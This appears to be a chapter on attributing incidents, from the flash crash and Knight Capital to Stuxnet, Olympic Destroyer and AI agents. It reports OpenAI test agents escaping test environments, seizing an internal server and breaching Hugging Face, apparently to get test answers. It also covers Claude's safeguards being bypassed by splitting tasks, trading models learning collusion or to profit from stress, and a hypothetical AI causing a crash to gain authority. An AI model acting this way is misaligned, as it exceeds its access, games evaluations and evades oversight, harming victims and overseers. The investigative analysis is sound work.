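The press took the staff report to blame one big sale, but CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*, the day after the report's release, that there was "no one culprit", and listed the nervous market and the shortage of buyers alongside the sale. In the terms used for blackouts, the sale is the leading candidate for the trigger, and the thin market was an underlying condition. The disagreement is mostly about how much each mattered. Rerunning the day without the sale would settle it, but that isn't possible.

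### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the crash. Kirilenko and his co-authors could test this because the CFTC gave them records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with account numbers, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They identified the 16 busiest accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. They used only data from the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect whether it was included.

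These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. As the price fell, the relationship between their purchases and price changes stayed much the same as on the earlier days, but it changed significantly for slower traders who also bought and sold all day.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues became more cautious about what this proves. In their 2014 version, they wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last orders at each price ahead of slower traders. In the version a journal accepted two years later, they said only that the trading pattern did not change, and declined to draw causal conclusions from their main comparison because prices and holdings affect each other.

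Unchanged behaviour is decent evidence that these firms had no special plan for 6 May. They may still have made the crash worse, since a trading pattern that is harmless in a calm market can do damage in a thin one. The same would be true of an AI trading model that behaved in a crash exactly as it had the week before.

The study also had two limitations that matter for attribution. The CFTC staff had based part of their account of the crash on its first draft, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. The data also contained only completed trades, so a trader who moved the price with orders that he cancelled would not have appeared in it.

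### The charges against Navinder Sarao

Five years later, the authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in Hounslow, west London, of doing exactly that. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once, a few price levels above the best offer. The software moved the orders as the price moved, so other traders could see them but could rarely trade with them. He eventually cancelled nearly all of them. This is spoofing, the practice of placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand.

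According to the complaint, Sarao's program ran continuously for over two hours immediately before the crash and put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the price. The CFTC said this contributed to an imbalance of orders, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. That claim is more modest than the one in many headlines, that he crashed the market.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, out of 22 counts in the indictment. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted that he had placed thousands of orders he did not mean to trade in order to move prices, that he had succeeded thousands of times, and that he had made at least $12.8 million from it. The summary of his admissions does not mention the flash crash.

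The conviction therefore established what Sarao did over five years and what he intended, but not whether the crash would have happened without him. He didn't need a crash, because he could profit from small price movements. By the CFTC's own count, he used the program on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015. The market crashed like this on only one of them, which suggests that his spoofing was not enough by itself to cause such a crash. Waddell & Reed's defenders could make much the same argument about its large sales. The spoofing and the sales could each have been one of several things that had to coincide.

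Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the charges were probably overblown. The prosecutors had shown criminal intent and an effect on prices, which together can easily be mistaken for proof that the defendant caused the crash. An inquiry that found an AI agent misbehaving on the day of a crash could make the same mistake.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

As trading opened on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, sent millions of unexplained orders to the New York Stock Exchange and other markets. In 45 minutes it bought and sold more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The market-data firm Nanex worked out from public data that in one stock Knight's program was making about 40 pairs of trades a second and losing about 15 cents on each pair.

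To outsiders, Knight Capital's trading could have been reckless speculation or an attempt to push prices around. Its losses made manipulation unlikely but did not rule it out, because a manipulator can lose money in one market to make more in another. Knight's internal records showed the cause, which the SEC set out in an order of October 2013. A technician had copied new software to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server began sending orders. The code that should have stopped those orders no longer worked with Power Peg.

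Knight's engineers then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which caused those servers to send unwanted orders too and increased the losses. For an investigator, though, this was almost a controlled experiment. Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls and did not accuse it of manipulation. The trading data had quickly shown which firm was responsible, but only the deployment records and the code showed that it was an accident. Nothing comparable could settle the flash crash, because its explanation is spread across thousands of accounts at competing firms. (The SEC responded by ordering a single database of share and options orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail.)

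### How prosecutors prove intent

Since 2010, American law has defined spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. Prosecutors can seldom observe this intent directly, so they infer it from several kinds of evidence.

One kind of evidence is the pattern of orders. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, the first person tried under the spoofing law, for his trading in 2011. About 36% of his small orders on the CME exchange traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones, according to figures cited by the appeals court that upheld his conviction. The small orders were on the side where he wanted to trade. It is hard to think of an honest strategy that produces such a gap, but a defendant can always suggest one.

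Instructions to programmers help rule out the innocent explanations. Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. Sarao also asked for custom software. According to the criminal complaint, he requested a function to cancel an order when the market came close to it.

Messages can also show intent, but they need careful reading. WNYC's *Trader Charged in Connection with Market 'Flash Crash'* reports that the complaint against Sarao quoted an email in which he bragged about insulting an exchange official who had questioned his trades. The email shows contempt for the exchange, but it does not show that he planned to cancel a particular order.

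Now suppose a firm trains a model by rewarding it for profit, and the model starts placing large orders and cancelling them. The order records are as good as before, but they support a weaker conclusion. Coscia's pattern was evidence of a design, and the design could be traced to Coscia, whereas the model may have arrived at the pattern through trial and error because it was profitable. The instructions may say only "maximise profit within these limits". Investigators could still read the firm's test results and its staff's messages to find out whether somebody noticed the spoofing and let it continue, but that would be evidence about the staff rather than the model.

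A firm that has kept a copy of its trading model can run it again, which would give investigators a kind of evidence that no human trader can provide. They could retrain the model in a simulated market where other traders ignore any order that doesn't trade, so that decoy orders are worthless. If the model then stopped placing large orders, investigators could conclude that those orders had been profitable because they misled other traders. Whether the model represented the orders as misleading is a harder question, and is part of the general problem of AI intent.

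In 2020 the Japanese researcher Takanobu Mizuta let a trading program evolve in an artificial market by keeping and varying its most profitable strategies. The best strategy it reached was market manipulation, which he had not built it to do. In a 2025 working paper, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported that simulated trading programs learned to earn the profits of a cartel without communicating. Some learned to punish rivals that traded too aggressively. Others shared a flaw in how they learned, which made them all trade too cautiously to compete. An investigator looking only at profits could mistake the second group for the first.

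### Models that learn to profit from stress

No program caused a crash in either experiment. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which sets out the views of the committee responsible for British financial stability, warned that autonomous trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. It added that collusion and other manipulation might emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

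The committee was describing a hypothetical scenario. It said autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used, and it reported no case of one provoking a crisis. In the Bank's 2024 survey, about half the firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, so they may struggle to explain a model's trades after a crisis.

The committee also worried that if many firms buy the same model or train on the same data, their systems may all sell at once in a bad week. Simultaneous selling across dozens of companies looks a lot like coordination, so investigators would have to check for a common supplier before suspecting any single model of having planned it.

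Official work since then has been broader. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* describes a letter published in April 2026, after a parliamentary committee had asked the Bank for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank replied that it was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and core financial markets. In July, the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks from cyberattacks and operational outages, which is a different concern from a trading model that favours volatility.

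### Profit and dependence

A model of the kind the Bank described would cause a crash to make money, so it would leave different evidence from an AI system that engineered a crash to make people depend on it.

A model can profit from a crash only if it already holds a position that gains when prices fall. Brokers and exchanges record positions, so investigators can look for unusual bets and check when the model placed them. Such bets are only a lead, because investors also place them to protect against losses. Waddell & Reed did this with its sale, which gained if the market fell. So did Universa, a hedge fund that also came under early suspicion, when it bought options that pay out in a crash.

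A model trying to make a firm depend on it would not need a position that profits from the crash. It could lose money, as Knight did, and still succeed if the firm then let it trade without human approval or put it in charge of risk for every desk. Its position records would show nothing suspicious, and its losses might even make it look innocent. The model would benefit weeks later, when people at the firm decided to give it more authority, and they might well have made the same decision after an ordinary crash that the model had handled well. Investigators would have to find out whether the model had connected the crash with that decision before it traded, which exchange records don't show.

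## Tracing a cyberattack to whoever was behind it

An exchange knows which firm placed each order, and the FAA knew whose technician had gone to El Dorado. But after a cyberattack, investigators often start without a name, because the attacker came in through other people's computers. Much of the investigation is spent finding out who acted, which governments and security companies have been practicing for almost thirty years.

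*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan 2014) treats attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty and rejects the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail to. Investigators work on three levels. On the technical level, they ask how the attack worked, including how the intruder got in and what the malicious code did. On the operational level, they ask what sort of operation it was, including how much preparation it needed and whether it belonged to a longer campaign. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why.

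Analysts check the answers at each level against the others. Suppose an intruder had caused the power cut imagined earlier by opening the circuit breakers. Rid and Buchanan point out that a minor power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. Officials who favour the warning shot should ask the technical analysts whether the intruder went straight to the breakers or explored the network first. If the intruder explored first, an accident becomes more likely, and any theory about which government was sending a warning loses much of its support.

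Log files may show exactly how an intruder got in, but code rarely reveals a motive. Investigators therefore rely more on judgement to work out who was behind an attack and why, and they are usually less certain of the answers.

### Clues and how they mislead

Attackers reuse code because writing it takes time. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage Iranian uranium centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the programs shared important parts that were not widely available. Most code is less distinctive. Many groups use the same common tools, some get their software from a shared supplier, and anyone with a copy of another group's program can borrow from it.

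Attackers also reuse servers and accounts. A rented server helps investigators because the hosting company has registration details and logs, but a hijacked server leads them to another victim. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, promoted the site under a username he also used in a post that included an email address with his real name. If he had used a stolen account, it would have led investigators to its innocent owner.

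Working hours can suggest where attackers live. In 2014, American prosecutors alleged that five Chinese military officers had set their servers to call for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch. Language can also help, as when Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in the file names of a spying program called Careto. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue easy to fake. Even genuine ones are imprecise, since many countries share a time zone or a language.

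The choice of target suggests who would benefit. Stolen card numbers point to criminals, while stolen military plans point to an intelligence agency. But the first victim may only be a way to reach another. In 2011, hackers broke into the security company RSA, and intruders reportedly used the stolen data to get into Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor.

Human sources and intercepted communications can reveal who gave the orders. In 1998, American officials discovered a campaign, later known as Moonlight Maze, in which intruders were taking data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. A military team added intercepts and human sources to the digital evidence. It also checked old overhead photographs of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The combined evidence supported a reasonably confident attribution to the Russian government. However,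 informants can lie, and agencies seldom publish intelligence that would expose its source.

The most convincing cases link several clues that would be hard to fake all at once. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the username "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. He then found Chen's online photo album, in which military hats and recognisable buildings led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

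### Stuxnet and the failing centrifuges

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of IR-1 centrifuges, which spin at about 1,000 revolutions a second. The design was old and the machines often broke, so Iran's engineers had built a system that shut off a failing centrifuge while the others kept running. Each shut-off machine appeared as a grey dot on the control room screens. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, notes that grey dots were so common that they appear in official press photographs from 2008.

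Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that ran the plant. An early version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while showing operators a repeating 21-second recording of normal sensor readings. A later version sped the centrifuges up by about a third for 15 minutes, and roughly a month later slowed them down and brought them back to speed. This version used no recording, but any display that took its figures from the infected controllers would have kept showing the normal speed.

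Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, thinks the attackers avoided destroying hundreds of machines at once because Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Extra stress would instead make centrifuges break early, and the engineers had seen centrifuges break before.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that normal breakage could reach 10% a year. With 8,692 machines installed at the peak, that would be about 870 a year, so losing 1,000 in a few months was abnormal but conceivable.

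They also considered a bad batch of parts. Most of the trouble was in one section of the plant, while an older section ran relatively well. A bad batch would not explain why the machines had worked for months before failing. They judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but left questions open. Three years later, Langner still wrote that the problems at Natanz could in theory have had a completely different cause. Analysts could infer the attackers' intentions from the code with far more clarity than they could measure the damage.

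People came across signs of the attack several times without recognising them. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the early version was circulating in November 2007. Somebody submitted a sample to a public virus-scanning site that year, but no antivirus company understood it. According to Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, an engineer at an Iranian contractor wrote on a Siemens user forum in July 2009 that a virus seemed to be spreading through his company's flash drives, but his scans found nothing. International inspectors noticed the unusual failure rate in January 2010 and could not explain it.

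Stuxnet was discovered because computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting. The owners called in VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security company, which reported the malicious files on 17 June 2010. At first they looked like an unusually sophisticated Windows virus. Symantec reported on 6 August, according to its *Stuxnet Dossier*, that Stuxnet could alter industrial controllers and hide the changes. On 16 September, according to Langner's *Stuxnet analysis*, his team published its conclusion that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. He says nobody wanted to believe this for months.

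Two kinds of evidence supported that conclusion. Stuxnet recorded the computers it infected, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The code also contained a normal motor speed of 1,064 revolutions a second. A government official had given Albright's institute exactly that figure for the IR-1 in mid-2008. That was two years before anyone outside the operation knew what Stuxnet was, so nobody could have adjusted his answer to fit the code.

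Researchers took almost three years from the code's first known release to recognise the sabotage and its target, and they still had no proof of who had written it. Langner thinks the early version might never have been discovered if its developers had not followed it with a more conspicuous one, so it is hard to say how many similar operations have been mistaken for wear and tear.

### Olympic Destroyer's planted evidence

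On 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony, a program that erased files hit computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Early suspicion fell on Russia, China and North Korea, according to Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags*. Within five days, the security company Recorded Future warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* that the mixture of similarities that pointed to different culprits might be a false flag, meaning evidence planted to make investigators blame someone else.

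The most persuasive clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Part of the program erased files in much the same way as Lazarus software. It also had an identical "Rich header", a hidden section that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file, listing the tools used to build it. The exact match suggested that the same people had built both programs on the same computers.

Kaspersky described on its research blog, Securelist, how it checked the header against the rest of the program. The header listed programming tools from the late 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and its start-up code came from tools released in 2010. When Kaspersky's analysts built an almost identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header. They concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

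Other details also didn't fit Lazarus well. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports that Lazarus had protected its software in earlier attacks with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer's password was "123". Kaspersky also found a second copy of the program with a genuine header, apparently built soon after the attack on the Olympic hotels. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

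This check removed the main reason to suspect North Korea, but it did not show who had planted the clue. A group could forge clumsy evidence against itself to look framed. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the real author an open question, but noted that the attackers had used services and methods previously seen with a Russian-speaking group. On 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, the British government publicly blamed Russia, as CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records. The same day, American prosecutors announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

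### The claim that attribution is impossible

Kaspersky's own researcher Vitaly Kamluk concluded from the case that attribution was "getting impossible", according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. The host of Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, told Zetter that you can never tell who carried out an attack unless they admit it. When he asked who was behind Stuxnet, she said the United States and Israel. The New York Times had reported the same in 2012, citing unnamed officials, but neither government has formally confirmed it.

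Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that much of the significant cyber activity has been attributed and that states have got better at attributing it. In December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony Pictures, 25 days after the attack came to light. The FBI described similarities in code and infrastructure but said it was withholding some evidence to protect its sources. Some outside experts were unconvinced, and in 2018 prosecutors published a far more detailed complaint.

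The public often can't see the evidence for such findings and has to take it on trust. The 2014 indictment of the five Chinese officers named the victims and dated the thefts, but gave less forensic detail than the security company Mandiant had published about the same unit 15 months earlier. In October 2012, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave a speech in which he described an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco two months earlier and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. The press took this as an accusation, though he hadn't stated a link or offered evidence for one.

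The delay before a public accusation also overstates how long the investigation took. The Washington Post reported in February 2018, about two weeks after the Olympic attack, that American intelligence officials already blamed Russian military spies. Governments then waited 32 months to make the accusation publicly. They may have needed time to gather evidence they could show in court, or had diplomatic reasons to wait.

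Outsiders occasionally get some confirmation. After Mandiant's report, the activity it described stopped for 41 days, which suggests Mandiant had found a real operation. But intruders have also disappeared after Kaspersky reports that named no suspect, so a halt in activity doesn't show that a report named the right culprit.

The claim is much more plausible for the first days of a crisis. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than attribution, and a president deciding how to respond to a blackout may have only hours. The record of successful attributions also covers only attacks that somebody recognised as attacks, so it is poor evidence about sabotage that passes for equipment failure.

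### When the attacker is an AI agent

Investigators developed these methods for human attackers, who have habits. An AI agent can write new code for each job instead of reusing old tools. Its code might still show which model wrote it, but thousands of people may be using that model for ordinary programming, so even after a perfect match investigators would have to sort through all of their accounts. An agent also has no native language or regular working hours for investigators to use as clues. Activity that continues all night, faster than anyone could type, suggests automation but gives little evidence of who started it.

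The best evidence from 2025 concerns an AI agent directed by people. That November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Because the group used accounts on Anthropic's service, the company could map the operation from its records and close the accounts, which took about ten days. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained logins that did not work. Anthropic published little of its evidence for blaming China, so outsiders could not check that finding any better than they could the Sony finding in 2014.

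The choice of target could badly mislead investigators, who would normally ask which government or criminal group wanted the attack. An AI agent acting for its own ends need not share any government's interests. But almost any attack on a power grid suits some government, and investigators tend to find the culprit they expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran was behind it. After a strange attack on a grid during a time of tension, investigators could blame a hostile neighbour on equally weak evidence.

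Knowing which model carried out a cyberattack might make attribution worse. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) says the intrusion by an agent from an OpenAI test would have caused an international crisis if the agent had been a Chinese company's model. Hugging Face had not worked out for itself that OpenAI was involved, according to Ingram in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*. A company's nationality is weak evidence of a government's intentions, particularly when people anywhere can rent or download the model.

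Intelligence agencies would also lose some of their usual sources. An AI agent has no resentful colleague for them to recruit and no photo album like Chen Ping's. But if it cooperated with other AI agents, their messages might be stored on a company's servers, where investigators could get them with a court order. That may be easier than intercepting messages between careful human spies.

A capable model also generally needs expensive, specialised chips to run, and it reaches its targets through accounts and network connections. Cloud companies bill for computing time, and model providers usually log requests. Investigators can trace an attack to a rented machine, find the account that paid for it, and check whether a model was sending that machine commands during the attack.

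Timing can shorten a list of accounts considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 accounts used the model that week, that the attack came in six separate bursts, and that an unrelated account had a 20% chance of being active during any one of them. If those chances were independent, the number of innocent accounts active in all six would be, on average,

$$5000 \times 0.2^6 = 0.32$$

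A match would then be a strong lead. But accounts that run all day would match every burst, so investigators would have to check separately what each of those accounts was doing.

These records have gaps. Companies delete logs, and some companies may be in countries that will not cooperate. The account may belong to someone whose password the agent stole. If the agent runs a freely downloadable model on its operator's own machines, no model provider will have a record of its requests, though the machines still need electricity and an internet connection.

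Because the grid company's agent has authorised access, it resembles an employee more than a hacker. Rid and Buchanan report that insiders are the most common cause among the few known cases of successful sabotage of industrial control systems. When investigators suspect an insider, they have a short list of suspects, but here the connection records would show only the company's own software operating as usual.

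Even a successful trace might not establish who was responsible for an attack. Rid and Buchanan's ultimate goal is to identify an organisation or a government, which is usually enough when the hackers are human. If an AI agent carried out the attack, the organisation might truthfully say that nobody there had ordered it. A government that had ordered an attack could falsely say the same, and the network records could look identical in both cases.

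## Identifying the AI system that acted

When an AI agent may have carried out an attack, investigators have to find out whether the intruder was an agent or a person. If it was an agent, they also have to find out which model it was, who was running it, and whether a person was directing it. Investigators had to do all of this after a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

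The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills. They seem to have been trying to get the answers to their test, and nobody has shown that they meant to cause a crisis. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew whose agents they were.

### An agent or a person

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and later put the total at about 17,600 over four and a half days.

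noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the fuller report that the company released on 27 July, gives daily figures. On the busiest day, 11 July, the intruder took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds around the clock. That rate points to automation but not necessarily to an AI, since a simple scanning program can send thousands of requests a second.

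How the intruder dealt with failure is better evidence. It worked from short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), so it kept losing its tools. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's description of how the intruder rebuilt them, recovered its communication channels and carried on. The intruder also switched channels when blocked and went back to leads it had dropped. A fixed script can do this only if its author foresaw each obstacle. A team of people could improvise just as well, but they would be unlikely to try thousands of routes when most led nowhere.

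Hugging Face's conclusion was therefore reasonable and turned out to be right, but it rested on what people usually do rather than on anything only an AI could have done. A group of patient people who wanted a rogue AI to take the blame could run scripts day and night and add many pointless actions.

Hugging Face used AI to read the log. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because a log full of real attack commands looks much like an attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. The intruder had split up, scrambled and compressed the data it sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found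 only a quarter of the stolen secrets that analysts found after replicating the scrambling key.

Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. The agents had taken over a badly secured program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. In a passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' own logs from this base while fighting off the intrusion and matched them with its platform's records. If the agents had erased those logs, Hugging Face would have had much less evidence.

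### Whether a person was directing it

An agent can carry out every step of an attack by itself and still be following a person's orders. Hugging Face's fuller report says that no human directed the individual steps. But the commands an agent runs are poor evidence of what its operator told it at the start, and these agents' instructions were on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's staff had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do and had told the agents to solve a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

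In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, by contrast, people chose the targets and decided when to extract stolen data. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that they got around Claude's safety rules by splitting the job into small steps and presenting each as legitimate security testing.

Experts outside Anthropic disputed how autonomous Claude had been. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the claim that Claude had done up to 90% of the work, partly because it had invented login details that people then had to correct. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial, but thought it was new for an AI to do so much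 of the orchestration.

This dispute matters less for attribution than it seems to, because the 90% measures how much of the work the software did, not who directed it. A person who picks 30 targets and approves each theft is directing the attack, even if software does nearly everything else. The best evidence of who directed the attack is what the operators typed. Anthropic had that evidence, while the experts had only its published account.

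Anthropic's monitoring flagged patterns of automated activity in its own products, so Anthropic knew from the start which model was involved and had to find the people. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew what the intruder had done but not which model was involved.

### Which model, and who was running it

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose safety rules someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents came from a developer testing its own models, a possibility Hugging Face had not listed. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so nobody outside OpenAI had samples of its output to compare with the logs.

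OpenAI discovered the connection almost by accident. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, working from a conference talk that OpenAI gave on 5 August.)

On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on Artifactory, the server from which its test agents downloaded software packages. Staff traced the activity to agents working on ExploitGym but saw no link with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service.

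They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to a break-in of its own. It also said that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account during its investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

Credentials are long random strings, so two companies will not hold the same one by chance. But the agents had picked up some Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and an unrelated intruder could have found those too. OpenAI says only that the shared credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the outside account made coincidence very unlikely.

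A victim's records can hold clues to an attacker's identity as well as show what kind of attacker it was. Roughly speaking, Hugging Face's records showed the kind of attacker, and the developer's records showed its identity. But Hugging Face also had a clue to the identity in the server's name, although the name alone could have meant that the same intruder had also hacked OpenAI. In hindsight, the stolen data was another clue, because the agents had opened five customer datasets that seemed to hold hacking exercises and their solutions, which are far more useful to a model taking a test than to a thief.

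OpenAI had its records all along but did not make the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI often tests several advanced models at once, and that one rogue agent is hard to spot in so much data. The 19 July alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. If those agents had not attacked, the identification might have taken much longer.

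No independent group has confirmed this sequence of events in full. OpenAI let two outside groups study the agents' behaviour, but METR (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the dates in scope, which ended on 13 July. Redwood Research says that OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. Hugging Face's account agrees with OpenAI's on the main points, which is some reassurance because the two companies had different interests.

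### Telling one agent from another

Hugging Face referred to "the agent", but Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. An investigator may therefore have to identify a model, a particular run of that model and the company responsible, and the evidence for each can differ.

Before July, OpenAI gave many of its agents the same Artifactory login, which made their runs harder to tell apart. A record of an action under that login narrows the search only to hundreds of agents. To identify the agent that acted, investigators would have to compare the time of the action with each agent's transcript, which records its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results.

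Tools can also pass between models. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen, together with code for forging logins, and used them to regain control of Artifactory. Reused code is one of the better clues for identifying a human hacking group, but here it would have led investigators to the wrong model within the right company.

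### How long it took to notice

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of several unauthorised acts by OpenAI's agents between May and July 2026. The dates below come from the two companies' accounts.

| What the agents did | When it began | Who noticed, and when | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left notes for one another on Artifactory | 12 May | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | OpenAI, 5 August |
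| Took administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | OpenAI staff, 5 July, after an outage | OpenAI, 5 August |
| Took over a Modal customer's program | 9 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Stole a signing key from the rebuilt Artifactory | 13 July | OpenAI staff, from 19 July | OpenAI, 5 August |

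Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about two days and told the public three days later. OpenAI's staff took between six days and two weeks to notice what was happening on their own server, and the public found out 17 to 71 days after that. Five related events are too few to support a general rule, but an obvious explanation for the difference is that a stranger had attacked Hugging Face, which had users to warn, while OpenAI's own software was misbehaving on its own machines, where nobody outside could see it.

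The dates on which OpenAI noticed the activity also make its response look slightly better than it was. On 27 June, one day after the agents took control of Artifactory, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym tests and advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had identified the system responsible but had not understood how serious the activity was.

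In the hypothetical power cut described earlier, the grid company would be in OpenAI's position, because outsiders would see only that the lights had gone out.

### What an agent leaves on its host

Investigators with access to the machine an agent ran on may be able to answer all three questions. OpenClaw is a free program that connects a language model to a person's messaging apps, files and command line. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed it on a test machine and saved a copy of the disk after each action they took with it. They compared the copies to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted.

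OpenClaw left behind a settings file that named the model and another file that held the API keys for the model's provider. Investigators could use those keys to ask the provider whose account they belonged to. OpenClaw also left transcripts of the user's messages, every tool call with its result, and any reasoning text that the provider had sent back. Deleting a conversation renamed its transcript but didn't erase it.

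A separate set of logs also listed the tool calls. If a call appears in those logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old, so investigators who arrive two days later may be unable to make this comparison.

To work out who was behind an action, Gruber and Hilgert trace it back through the transcript to whatever prompted it. They then put it in one of four classes. In the case of the grid company's maintenance agent, these might look as follows:

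- *Directly instructed*: an engineer told the agent to take a particular line out of service on Tuesday.
- *Interpreted*: she told it to catch up on maintenance before the summer, and it chose the line and the day.
- *Self-initiated*: nobody had asked for any maintenance.
- *Indeterminate*: the records do not show where the action came from.

Investigators can easily misjudge whether an AI system acted on a person's instructions. OpenClaw can run scheduled tasks, so an action with no request just before it may look self-initiated even though a person set it up weeks earlier. Conversely, when one OpenClaw agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the first agent's instructions as coming from the "user", so an investigator who read only that transcript could wrongly conclude that a person had given them.

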